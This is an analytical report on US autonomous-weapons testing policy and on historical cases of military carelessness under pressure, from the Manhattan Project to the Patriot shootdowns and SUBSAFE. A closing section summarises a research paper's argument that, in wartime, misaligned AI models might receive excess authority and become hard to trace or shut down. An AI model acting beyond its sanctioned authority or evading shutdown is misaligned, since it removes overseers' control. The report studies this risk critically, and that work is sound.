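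Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review if they aren't meant to work autonomously in any mode. So are autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to objects, such as jamming. The other two exemptions cover operator-supervised weapons that fire at objects such as missiles and drones, either to defend crewed platforms and bases with people on them or to defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Defensive weapons can still kill the wrong people, as American Patriot batteries did when they shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

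A change of orders can make a semi-autonomous weapon autonomous, so somebody has to notice when a weapon no longer qualifies for the exemption. Just Security describes Anduril's Altius drones, which can find and track targets and coordinate with one another. Their operators reportedly make the final decision to attack, and a commander who wanted to hand that decision to the drones would need specific approval. But the boundary is not always clear. In Just Security's example, an operator sends a swarm against a formation of tanks, and the tanks scatter before it arrives. The directive does not explain whether the drones may then hunt the tanks one by one.

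The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but other parts of the directive still require the weapon to be tested and its legality reviewed. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board has broader power, since it can waive any non-statutory requirement.

The public does not know how often officials have used the review or the waiver. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes a Pentagon spokesperson who said in March 2019, more than six years after the first directive, that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. In August 2023 an official said the department had started using the process but that he could not discuss it publicly. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department was still largely silent about specific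 weapons. Human Rights Watch has asked the department to make the reviews transparent and limit the waivers. Recent defence acts require the Pentagon to tell Congress about its approvals of lethal autonomous weapons and its waivers, so some legislators may know more than the public.

### The revision due in September 2026

The Pentagon has not yet published the directive update that President Trump ordered in June, so the 2023 text appears to remain in force. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also requires the Pentagon to review the directive every year, the first fixed revision cycle in its history, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Some new guidance may be secret, because the memorandum is to have a classified annex.

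Trump asked for both speed and control, so it is hard to predict whether a revision would loosen the rules. The control measures he requested included a plan for an AI test range and standard test methods within 120 days.

Senator Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, questioned whether 90 days was enough time to analyse the risks. In a letter to the Pentagon, he asked how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons from killing American troops. He also warned that an adversary might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon to cause an accident, which could lead allies to restrict American access to their bases.

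### Why testing takes so long

Suppose that a weapon fails with an unknown probability p and that each trial is independent of the others. The chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. When that chance falls to 5%, testers who have seen no failures can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below p. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for n gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

To support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, testers need 299 trials without a failure. For a rate below 0.1%, they need 2,995. A team that runs ten trials every working day would finish the 299 trials in six weeks and the 2,995 in about 14 months. If the team allowed for one failure, the 1% claim would require 473 trials instead of 299.

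A software update weakens the result because the earlier trials tested a different program. Some of the old evidence still counts if engineers can show that the update changed only the battery display, for example. They can rarely show that a change was so limited after retraining a neural network, because the new weights may affect every decision. The directive therefore requires further tests after a change, using automated tools such as simulation wherever feasible. At ten trials a day, a maker that updates its drone every three weeks could run about 150 between versions. Even if all 150 succeeded, testers could rule out only failure rates above about 2%.

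Recent Pentagon software rules keep some checks on updates. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that, since September 2026, the rules have required developers to treat AI-written code as unverified and a person to approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function. But reading the code doesn't show how the weapon behaves in conditions such as fog.

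Trials in one terrain can also miss failures that occur in another. A drone that fails one time in five over snow could pass 299 trials in a desert. Simulation can cover far more conditions, but only those its programmers thought to include.

An enemy who adapts weakens the calculation further, because he looks for whatever makes the weapon fail. If a certain paint pattern always fools a drone's camera, it might never appear in the trials and then appear on every enemy vehicle a month later. The drone's failure rate would jump even though the drone had not changed, and nobody could have predicted the jump from the earlier trials.

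Programs that test well separately can be less reliable together. If an attack depends on five programs, each right 99% of the time and failing independently, all five are right only about 95% of the time. CSIS proposes treating a software-driven kill chain as a weapon system in its own right, which could extend the directive's testing rules to programs that recommend targets.

### What the Pentagon has cut or shortened

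The Pentagon saves some of the time at the first step, setting requirements. In August 2025 it abolished the system through which the Joint Staff had approved many of the military services' requirements. This removed a chance for someone outside a service to object to a vague requirement, though it cancelled no tests.

The clearest cut to testing came in May 2025, when Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink from 94 staff to 46, leaving 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. He said an internal review had found that the office slowed weapons delivery by doing redundant work that the law did not require. He expected to save more than $300 million a year. The salaries of 48 people would account for only a small part of that, so most of the saving would have to come from contractors and other test support.

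The services kept their own test agencies, so operational testing continued after the order. But a service that has promoted a weapon for years wants it to pass, and DOT&E was the tester with the least stake in the result. DOT&E oversaw more than 200 programmes, and it now has fewer than one person for every four of them.

The cut may do the most harm to weapons that the Pentagon fields quickly, because testing less beforehand makes the military depend more on data collected after a weapon enters service. Under the directive, DOT&E sets standards for collecting that data and helps decide when changes need more testing.

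The Senate's proposed robotics command would test the same weapons it promotes, and the Pentagon is reorganising in that direction. National Law Review lists the new portfolio office for unmanned systems as the body to watch for developmental testing. For operational testing, it lists Joint Task Force Autonomous Warfare, which also handles training and deployment.

Hegseth's counter-drone memo of September 2026, under which officials must treat delay as an operational risk, also changes the approval process. According to the Pentagon's announcement, reproduced in the St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, lawyers should generally finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the necessary information. A service may not repeat a safety review of the same system, configuration and use unless a material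 change creates a new risk. If an official does not answer a request within 30 days, the requester notifies Hegseth's office.

Much of this cuts duplicate testing without reducing safety. If the Navy has tested a jammer properly, the Army learns little by repeating the test in the same conditions. The ten-day limit seems reasonable when the evidence is complete, although it leaves lawyers little time to ask for more trials.

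Other parts of the memo give officials who are unsure about a weapon a personal reason to approve it. Executive Gov reports that anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a task force. The Pentagon's announcement mentions no matching duty for anyone who approves one.

The interim approvals the memo allows are sensible if officials know how little a short series of tests can prove. Thirty trials without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of almost 10%.

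Hegseth issued a "corrected copy" of the memo in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The memo covers only defences against drones, and the Pentagon said that it does not authorise anyone to compromise safety. But many counter-drone weapons can use the directive's exemptions for supervised defence. Weapons that do so skip the senior review, so they depend more on the ordinary reviews that Hegseth wants officials to finish sooner.

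### Failed trials in 2025

Trials are supposed to find failures, so a failed trial is not in itself evidence of carelessness. It matters more whether the trial endangered people and whether the testers looked for the cause before continuing.

In May 2025, more than a dozen drone boats running Anduril's Lattice software rejected their commands during a Navy trial off California, the Wall Street Journal reported. The intended fail-safe left them shut down and drifting, a hazard to other vessels. Sailors later warned of safety violations and a possible loss of life. Anduril described such failures as a normal part of weapons development. The failure was a useful finding, but the sailors' warnings suggest that the trial was run carelessly.

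Reuters reported two more accidents with Navy drone boats that summer. In one, a boat made by BlackSea Technologies suddenly accelerated while a crewed boat was towing it. The crewed boat capsized and threw its captain into the water, but he survived. Weeks later, a software fault left one drone boat stationary, and a BlackSea boat hit it and vaulted over its deck.

People familiar with the programme blamed software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and another supplier's autonomy software. The Pentagon suspended a contract worth almost $20 million with L3Harris, which provided some of that software. The makers gave no detailed public explanation.

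The capsizing looks like carelessness, because a towing crew must be certain that the towed boat's engine cannot start. The collision is closer to testing that worked, because neither boat had anyone aboard and the Pentagon stopped work with a supplier afterwards. But it was also the second serious accident in a few weeks, which suggests that the Navy may have resumed trials too soon.

Two of Anduril's Altius drones also crashed during Air Force trials in Florida in late 2025, and one fell about 2,400 metres, according to Reuters. In August, a trial of the company's Anvil interceptor, which rams other drones, started a fire that burned about nine hectares in Oregon. Anduril replied to its critics that it tests often, expects failures and fixes the problems it finds. That is a fair defence of the Altius crashes, which happened on a military range, but a weaker one of the fire, because a crash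 igniting dry ground in August is foreseeable.

The Army found security faults in an early version of Next Generation Command and Control, a battlefield network that Anduril was building with Palantir and other companies. In a September 2025 memo, the Army's technology staff rated that version "very high risk". They could not control who saw which information, monitor what users did or verify that the software was secure. One application had 25 serious vulnerabilities. Anduril replied that the memo described an outdated version, Palantir said the review had found no vulnerabilities in its platform, and the Army said it had since dealt with the problems.

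The Army's review worked, since it found the faults in a prototype. But controlling who sees what is basic to a military network, and if developers add that control late, everyone may already depend on an insecure design.

Most of these failures became public through leaks, so they are poor evidence of how common such accidents are. They also cannot be used to measure the main danger of less testing, which is that a fault goes undetected because the trial that would have found it was cancelled.

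### The case for speed

Low prices can make testing easier. If every trial destroyed a $1,000 drone, 2,995 trials would use up about $3 million worth of drones. If every trial destroyed a $2 million missile, 299 trials would use up almost $600 million worth of missiles. A cheap drone can therefore have a much longer test record than an expensive missile, if its maker leaves enough time between updates to run the trials.

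Frequent field trials can also reveal faults that a slow programme misses. A weapon that spends five years in development may pass its tests against jammers that the enemy no longer uses. Soldiers handle equipment in ways that engineers do not expect, and parts that work on their own may fail when combined, as they did on the Navy's boats. Monthly trials at sea may reveal more than a single elaborate trial at the end of development, when changing the design is expensive.

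Delaying a defensive weapon can also lead to deaths. In January 2024 a drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a base in Jordan. Suppose 100 drones attack a base over a year. If the current defence would stop 70 of them and a new one would stop 90, another year of tests would let 20 more drones through. To justify the wait, the tests would have to prevent comparable harm, such as the new weapon shooting down a friendly helicopter.

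A commander can use recent attacks to estimate the harm from delay, but he needs trials to estimate the risk to the helicopter. An official who compares the two with little test data is therefore likely to give too little weight to the risk to the helicopter, even if he is trying to be fair.

This argument best supports early, limited use. A base could use a new interceptor against real attacks while keeping it away from flight paths, reporting every error and withdrawing it if errors exceed a set number. The interceptor would protect people while its operators collected data. The argument is weaker for a weapon that searches for targets in a town, because an early error there may kill civilians.

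### Laws that apply to military AI

The European Union's AI Act does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the developer is a company or a government. EU treaties leave national security to the member states. The act treats a program that ranks job applicants as high-risk but does not cover one that picks targets for a drone. A developer that also sells its system for civilian use must follow the act for that use, so some safety work may carry over to the military version.

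The main international rule is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. It requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Many lawyers think that "means or method" includes targeting software, which would make Article 36 broader than the American directive.

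More than 170 states belong to the protocol, including Russia, China and Ukraine. The United States and Israel do not, although the Pentagon reviews new weapons under its own policy. Article 36 is hard to enforce because no outside body checks the reviews and states do not have to publish them. The article also sets no maximum error rate and does not specify when a software update makes an existing weapon count as new.

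The US Congress sets some rules through the annual defence authorisation act. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the act for fiscal year 2026 contained nearly two dozen provisions on AI, many meant to speed its adoption. It also created a committee of senior officials to plan how the Pentagon evaluates advanced AI and reduces its risks, and required a standard framework for assessing the models already in use.

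The drafts for fiscal year 2027 address autonomous weapons more directly. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved rules for these weapons and for military AI, but otherwise largely supported wider use of AI agents. The House committee's shorter version would require the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 and consider many of the same issues. It is uncertain whether the new rules will pass.

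The Senate draft would also make the Pentagon study whether using AI erodes soldiers' essential skills. This matters for automation bias because an operator who no longer practises identifying targets is less able to catch a machine's mistake.

If Congress wrote the senior review of autonomous weapons into the act, neither Hegseth's board nor a future defence secretary could remove it without new legislation.

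## Whether wartime made engineers careless: the record before AI

A smaller test office and shorter deadlines make faults easier to miss, but nobody yet knows how many accidents will result. Earlier wars offer better evidence because armed forces have since released many of their accident records. For each case, it helps to know what pressure people faced, which precautions they dropped or kept, what happened, and whether the pressure caused it.

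### The Manhattan Project

For most of the war, the builders of the first atomic bomb feared that Germany would build one first. In 1942 Edward Teller, one of the physicists, asked whether a bomb could heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei, releasing energy that would ignite more air until the whole atmosphere burned. Robert Oppenheimer traveled to Michigan to discuss the question with Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project. According to Physics Today, they concluded that they needed more experiments to rule it out. Hans Bethe estimated that the temperature and pressure would be too low, but nobody had yet measured how readily the nuclei fuse.

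The calculation compares the energy that burning air gains from fusion with the energy it loses as radiation. If losses exceed gains at every temperature, the reaction dies out. Los Alamos physicists who set out the argument in 1946, a year after the first test, found that they did. The margin was smallest at around 100 billion degrees, where losses were about 1.6 times gains, but no bomb they were considering could make a large volume of air nearly that hot. They still thought more work "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. Bethe (2020), in an article written soon after the war, reached the same conclusion by comparing a bomb with a star. He argued that nuclear reactions in the air around a bomb would be less frequent than those in stars, and that even the sun would need several million years to use up its carbon.

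The popular story that the project's leaders agreed on an acceptable risk of destroying the world comes from an article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959 after interviewing Compton. According to Nautilus, Compton would proceed only if the chance was below three in a million. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives the figure as slightly less than one in three million, about a ninth of that. Neither number comes from a wartime document, and the calculation could not have produced either, because it gives a ratio of losses to gains, not a probability. Bethe told Horgan that it had never occurred to him that the bomb would set the atmosphere on fire. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reports that physicists already knew this was impossible when Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on it before the Trinity test of July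 1945.

The threshold is therefore doubtful, but the physicists did carry out the check, and they did so when they were most afraid of losing the race. Its weakness was that nobody outside the project reviewed it. Weapon designers do overlook reactions. In 1954 they missed one in a form of lithium, and the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb exploded with about 15 megatons instead of the five or six they expected.

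The Manhattan Project took less care with a danger to people outside it. Before the Trinity test, the Army prepared to evacuate nearby residents of New Mexico but did not warn them, because the bomb was secret. Fallout from the test burned cattle downwind.

Los Alamos also lost two scientists to criticality accidents, in which nuclear material unintentionally starts a self-sustaining chain reaction. Scientists there measured how close a plutonium core was to that point by placing neutron-reflecting material around it by hand. On 21 August 1945 Harry Daghlian was doing this at night with only a guard in the room when he dropped a brick of tungsten carbide onto the core. He died 25 days later. On 21 May 1946 Louis Slotin was demonstrating a similar experiment on the same core, which sat inside a beryllium shell. Spacers normally kept the two halves of the shell apart, but Slotin removed them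 and held the shell open with a screwdriver. The screwdriver slipped, and he died nine days later.

Japan had announced its surrender on 15 August 1945, so neither Daghlian nor Slotin was hurrying to end the war. The laboratory still had deadlines, including nuclear tests at Bikini in the summer of 1946, but none of them required Slotin to use a screwdriver in his experiment. Wartime habits may have outlasted the war. Los Alamos had at least two accidental chain reactions in the first half of 1945, none of them fatal, and it continued to assemble cores by hand after Daghlian died. It moved the operators a quarter of a mile away only after Slotin died.

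Familiarity with a dangerous job is an equally good explanation for carelessness, and it can develop in peacetime. In 1999, workers at a civilian fuel plant in Tokaimura, Japan, poured uranium solution from buckets to save time and started a chain reaction that killed two of them.

### Pilots trained in a hurry

American military flying is a better test, because the Army counted every accident and every hour flown. *Personnel, Training and Crews* shows that the Army's air arm grew from 51,185 people in 1940 to almost 2.2 million in 1943. *Fatal Army Air Forces Aviation Accidents in the United States, 1941-1945* lists 6,350 fatal crashes at home that killed more than 15,530 people.

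The War Department had expected accidents to increase. In *Expect Rise in Air Accidents*, a newspaper report from early in the expansion, officials explained that the average pilot would have less experience. They also argued that the accident rate was a fairer measure of safety than the number of accidents. The Army's figures for flying in the continental United States, much of it training, give both. (The 1940 row also includes flying overseas.)

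| Fiscal year, to June | Accidents | Per 100,000 flying hours | Fatal accidents | Per 100,000 flying hours | Deaths | Per 100,000 flying hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 478 | 51 | 46 | 5 | 90 | 10 |
| 1941 | 1,304 | 58 | 116 | 5 | 199 | 9 |
| 1942 | 5,612 | 74 | 582 | 8 | 1,096 | 14 |
| 1943 | 15,652 | 70 | 1,719 | 8 | 4,209 | 19 |
| 1944 | 20,883 | 54 | 2,272 | 6 | 5,616 | 14 |
| 1945 | 10,798 | 42 | 1,378 | 5 | 3,719 | 15 |

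Yearly accidents rose about 44-fold between 1940 and 1944, but flying hours rose about 41-fold, so more flying explains nearly all of the increase.

The accident rates show that flying became more dangerous in 1942 and 1943. At the 1940 rate, the hours flown in fiscal year 1943 would have led to about 1,100 fatal accidents. The Army had 1,719, so the higher rate accounted for roughly 600 of them. TIME's *Army & Navy* column reported that the death rate in training had also risen, from 13 per 1,000 student pilots before the war to 20 per 1,000 since it began.

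By 1945 the overall accident rate was lower than before the war, and the fatal accident rate had returned to its 1940 level. But the average fatal crash killed 2.7 people instead of two, probably because the Army was flying more large aircraft, so deaths per flying hour stayed higher.

The Army's flying accident rate in the first eight months of 1942 was below its average for 1930 to 1940 but clearly above its 1940 rate. The rate had fallen from 144 per 100,000 hours in 1930 to 51 in 1940. Another TIME column congratulated the Army for beating the average.

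Inexperience explains the setback better than carelessness does, and the Army learned quickly. Its B-26 bomber had 162 accidents per 100,000 flying hours in the United States in 1942. A Senate committee investigated, the maker enlarged the wing, and the Army improved its training. The rate fell to 65 in 1943, 37 in 1944 and 31 in 1945. Wartime pressure killed trainees who would have survived a slower programme, but it also led to so many accidents in so short a time that the Army could see what was causing them.

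### A torpedo that peace had left untested

The Navy's neglect of the Mark 14 torpedo came before the war. American submarines carried it into battle in December 1941, and it often ran about three metres too deep, exploded early, or struck a ship without exploding. Each torpedo cost about $10,000, so the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance was reluctant to destroy them in tests between the wars. It had tried the magnetic exploder, which was meant to go off beneath a ship's hull, against a real target only twice, both times in 1926, and one of those shots failed.

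Submarine captains began reporting torpedo failures within weeks of Pearl Harbor. The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance blamed the crews. It had overseen the torpedo's design, production and testing, so admitting a fault would have meant admitting its own mistake. In June 1942 Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood's staff fired torpedoes through a fishing net in Australia and measured how far below the surface the holes were. In August the bureau accepted that the torpedoes ran too deep.

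Each fault had hidden another. Once the torpedoes ran at the right depth, it became clear that the magnetic exploders were going off early, and in mid-1943 admirals began ordering crews to disable them. That left crews with the contact exploder, which tended to jam when a torpedo hit squarely. That July the submarine Tinosa fired 15 torpedoes at one Japanese ship, and 11 did not explode. The Navy fired more torpedoes at cliffs in Hawaii, found the fault and corrected it by the autumn, almost two years after the first complaints.

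Peacetime thrift and secrecy had caused these defects. A navy that rarely fires its weapons in peacetime may not know whether they work. War exposed the defects and gave submariners an urgent reason to demand repairs. German submarines had similar trouble with torpedo depth and magnetic exploders off Norway in 1940, so the American bureau was not uniquely incompetent.

### Nuclear bombers on alert

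For most of the 1960s the US Air Force kept B-52 bombers in the air with hydrogen bombs aboard, so that a surprise Soviet attack could not destroy all of them on the ground. On 17 January 1966 one collided with a tanker while refuelling over Palomares in Spain. Seven airmen died. The conventional explosives in two of the bomber's four bombs detonated and scattered plutonium over farmland, and the Navy took about 80 days to recover another bomb from the sea. On 21 January 1968 a cabin fire forced the crew of another B-52 to abandon it near Thule, an American base in Greenland. One man died, and the conventional explosives in all four bombs detonated when the plane hit the sea ice.

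Neither Palomares nor Thule became a nuclear disaster on the scale of a detonation, partly because designers had arranged the bombs' explosives so that setting them off at one point would not trigger a nuclear explosion. The Air Force kept this precaution, but it also accepted thousands of hours of refuelling and flying with live weapons, which made ordinary aviation accidents inevitable. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, proposed ending the flights after Palomares, but commanders objected and he settled for fewer. The flights ended after Thule. Fear of attack explains why the bombers were carrying live weapons, but not the Thule fire, which began because someone had put seat cushions near a heating vent.

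Political scientist Scott Sagan used these events in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) to compare two theories. Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, had studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control and argued that some organisations run dangerous technology with very few accidents. They credited backup systems, constant training, learning from mistakes and leaders who put safety first. Sociologist Charles Perrow thought that serious accidents were inevitable in systems that have complicated interactions between their parts and leave little time to intervene.

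Sagan expected the record of the nuclear forces to support the Berkeley group's view, because the forces had money, discipline and every reason to be careful. Instead, he found a long series of near misses. The crew of the bomber at Thule watched the base's early-warning radar as a backup, so that if contact was lost, headquarters could tell an attack from a broken telephone line. But if the bomber had crashed into the radar station, the loss of contact might have looked like the start of a war. Sagan also found that commanders tended to blame individuals and keep accidents secret, which made it harder to learn from them.

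La Porte replied that his group had explained how some organisations achieve unusual reliability and had never promised that accidents could be avoided altogether. Defenders of the nuclear forces can also point out that an accident has never caused a nuclear explosion, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The Pentagon has acknowledged 32 serious accidents involving nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. Even if these were independent and comparable trials, 32 without a nuclear explosion would rule out only a chance above about 9% per accident. Some of the weapons lacked their nuclear cores and could not have produced a nuclear explosion at all. Confidence in the weapons' safety therefore has to rest mainly on their design and on laboratory tests.

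### Patriot in 2003

The Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen. Fox News reported that an American fighter also bombed a Patriot radar that was mistakenly tracking it.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the defence secretary, still considered Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, eight successfully and the ninth probably so. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. With about 60 batteries operating, there were potentially millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat, so even a very rare error could kill people.

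The board found that batteries could not reliably share what they saw with other air defences, so a crew might be working almost alone. It also found that the radio system that distinguishes friendly aircraft from enemy ones performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. Finally, the board faulted the Army for using a largely automatic procedure and training crews to trust the software, an approach that would have suited a heavy missile attack but not a sky full of friendly aircraft.

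John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, had warned about this. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the system's semi-automatic mode, in which a person must authorise each shot, and its automatic mode, in which it fires unless a person stops it. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for fighting a nuclear war in space, where a wrong shot mattered much less. Early studies found the mode too "brittle" for ordinary air defence, meaning that it handled unusual or ambiguous situations badly, and the Army at first advised against using it.

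Practice changed after the Gulf War of 1991. During the war, crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles because the engagements were too fast and complex for manual control. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but the Army was confident after the war. Hawley wrote that self-congratulation led to complacency, which led to unwarranted trust in the machine. He wrote a paper on the dangers in 1992 but could not persuade the people who designed the system and its training.

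In automation bias, people usually either act on a wrong alert or miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. The loss of the Tornado resembles the first, since the software classified the aircraft as a radar-homing missile and the crew had learned to trust the software. The F-18 case is more complicated. After the first shooting, commanders kept their launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before firing. Then radar interference produced a false missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters told crews to bring their launchers to ready. He meant them to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. Hawley thought the officer either did not know this or forgot it under stress, which is confusion about what the machine will do rather than too much trust in its output.

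An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer. Hawley disagreed, because the crews in both incidents had done what the Army trained them to do. He had been right beforehand, which might incline him to see the accidents as proof of his theory, but the Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions about trust and training.

The board recommended giving operators more control. This is sensible for Patriot, but human control can fail too. In July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes, while fighting Iranian gunboats, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded the airliner as climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them, as an attacker would.

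Hawley came to doubt that supervising an automated weapon can ever be easy. In 2004 the general in charge of Army air defence training asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The shortage of time in that last minute was a real wartime pressure, but the failure to prepare for it dated from twelve years of relative peace.

### Submarine safety after the Thresher

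On 10 April 1963 the American nuclear submarine Thresher sank during a deep test dive with 129 people aboard. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, told Congress what the Navy thinks happened. The ship had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last stay in the shipyard, inspectors tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on condition that this did not delay the ship. Fourteen per cent of those tested were substandard, which suggests the ship had more than 400 bad joints. One or more probably burst, and spray then shut down the reactor. Ice probably blocked the air pipes that should have emptied the ballast tanks and brought the ship up.

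This is one of the clearest examples of haste undermining a test. The inspectors had found the danger, but the schedule kept them from checking the other 95% of the joints.

The Navy's response was unusually strict. At the height of the Cold War, it immediately limited how deep all its submarines could dive, and it created the SUBSAFE programme within two months. SUBSAFE covers only what keeps water out and lets a submarine return to the surface. Every job it covers must leave written evidence that the work met the requirements, and the Navy does not certify a submarine without that evidence, however good the work was. NAVSEA, the Navy command that runs the programme, can trace some materials to the quarry they came from.

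SUBSAFE also assigns safety oversight to two bodies that don't answer to the programme managers, who are responsible for cost and schedule. A technical authority sets the standards and decides whether to allow exceptions, and a safety office audits the work.

The United States lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, and one since, the Scorpion in 1968. The Navy had not certified Scorpion under SUBSAFE, and Sullivan said the evidence pointed to a cause that the programme would not have addressed. Comparing 16 with one exaggerates the improvement, because the earlier period includes primitive boats and two world wars. Four of the 16 were old vessels of First World War design that sank between 1942 and 1944. The 18 years after 1945 are a fairer baseline. The Navy lost three submarines in that period, and at the same rate it would have lost six or seven more by 2003.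 Better technology may explain part of the difference, but SUBSAFE probably explains much of it.

The Soviet navy had a worse safety record in the same contest. It lost three nuclear submarines at sea to accidents between 1970 and 1989, and several others had reactor accidents that killed crew members. The comparison is only suggestive, because three is a small number and the Soviet fleet was larger. It fits the race models, in which a state that is behind has more reason to take risks, and it shows that rivalry did not make both sides equally careless.

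SUBSAFE, the Navy's submarine safety program, nearly decayed. Reviews in the mid-1980s found "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success", and staff had begun to treat requirements as goals. The Navy made the safety office independent in 1985, and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 added urgency. Staff now listen to a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing in their annual training.

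### Which conditions went with care

| Case | Pressure | Precaution | Result | Was wartime pressure the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric ignition, 1942–46 | Fear of a German bomb | Kept: physicists checked the danger | No ignition | No harm to explain |
| Daghlian and Slotin, 1945–46 | Post-war deadlines | Dropped: a colleague present; spacers | Two deaths | Perhaps through habit |
| Army flying, 1941–45 | Very rapid expansion | Weakened: less experienced pilots | Higher accident rate, then recovery | Yes, for about two years |
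| Mark 14 torpedo, 1926–43 | Peacetime thrift, then war | Dropped before the war: realistic tests | Almost two years of failures | No, war exposed the faults |
| Nuclear alert flights, 1960s | Fear of surprise attack | Kept: safer bomb design. Dropped: leaving bombs on the ground | Deaths and contamination, no nuclear explosion | Yes, through exposure |
| Patriot, 2003 | Seconds to stop a missile | Dropped before the war: caution about automatic mode | Three deaths | Partly |
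| SUBSAFE, from 1963 | Cold War rivalry | Strengthened: independent certification | No certified submarine lost | No, care survived the pressure |

These cases cannot show how often pressure makes engineers careless, because historians did not choose them at random. People write books about crashes and sunken ships, but there is little to write about a wartime programme that tested its product properly and hurt nobody. Even SUBSAFE owes its fame to two disasters, since Sullivan described it to Congress after the loss of the shuttle Columbia, when NASA was studying the Navy's methods. Secrecy has the opposite effect, because it hides accidents. The Army's flying figures are the least affected by either problem, because they include every accident and every hour flown. They show that flying became more dangerous for a time, but not that care collapsed.

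The cases are more useful for comparing the conditions under which people stayed careful. One condition was that failure would visibly hurt the people making the decisions. Many submarine designers and senior managers go to sea on each boat's trials, and the physicists who checked whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere would have died if it had. The people living downwind of Trinity and the farmers of Palomares had no say in the decisions that endangered them. Danger to the users alone isn't enough. Submariners suffered from the Mark 14 torpedo's faults from the first weeks of the war, but the officials who could fix it were safe at home.

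Engineering was also more careful where someone independent had the power to act on safety concerns. Hawley understood the danger of automatic mode eleven years before the shootings but could only write a paper about it. The Navy's technical authority, by contrast, can refuse to approve a substandard part even if that causes a delay.

Organisations also needed time to learn, and they needed many failures that were small enough to survive. The Army had both when it retrained its B-26 crews. Patriot crews had ten days between the loss of the Tornado and the loss of the F-18, and the precaution that commanders improvised in that time helped to cause the second shootdown. But long quiet periods also made people careless. SUBSAFE's standards had slipped about twenty years after the Thresher sank, and the Army's trust in Patriot grew for twelve years after 1991, a period with few events that could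 have corrected it.

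## What recent wars show about tolerance for error

Armed forces now use AI in several wars, so evidence about carelessness no longer has to come from older weapons such as torpedoes and bombers. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) makes the most direct argument that such wars make AI less safe. Most earlier researchers had studied war between great powers. This paper covers all other wars, including civil wars, proxy wars and wars between a great power and a weaker state, so its argument applies to Ukraine, Gaza and Iran.

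They argue that a long war makes delay more damaging and leaves an army short of staff and money. Aligning a model takes time and skilled people, so leaders may put an imperfectly aligned one into command, logistics or intelligence work. They may also give it more information and authority than they would in peacetime, because it is replacing officers they no longer have. Fighting also makes a malfunction harder to deal with, because inspectors may not hear about it, may be unable to trace it to the AI, and may have no safe way to reach the system and shut it down.

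The argument depends on the assumptions that safety takes time or resources, as in the race models, and that leaders fear losing the war more than they fear a malfunction. Kempkey and colleagues concede that people at war may instead prefer slower deployment of predictable tools, because a failure in battle can be a military or political disaster. They also do not know whether war adds much to the pressure that ordinary AI competition already creates.

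The paper calls loss of control the most speculative of the three dangers it studies and doesn't give even rough numbers for it. The other two are escalation to a great-power war and terrorism. The summary calls the argument about hasty deployment "plausible but highly conditional", but a later passage says it "seems plausible and likely". The first wording fits the evidence better, because the paper's discussion of loss of control describes no army that fielded a misaligned model under pressure.

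The wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran provide only partial evidence of how military and state pressure affects AI safety, since nobody has shown that a military AI system in any of them pursued a goal of its own. They are better evidence on the simpler question of whether people under pressure accept more mistakes from a machine than they did before.

### Ukraine and Russia

Most Ukrainian attack drones still need a person to find the target. According to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, AI helps them navigate and recognise and track targets, but they typically do not find, select and attack a target on their own. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reached a similar view of the Ukrainian and Russian armies in mid-2025.

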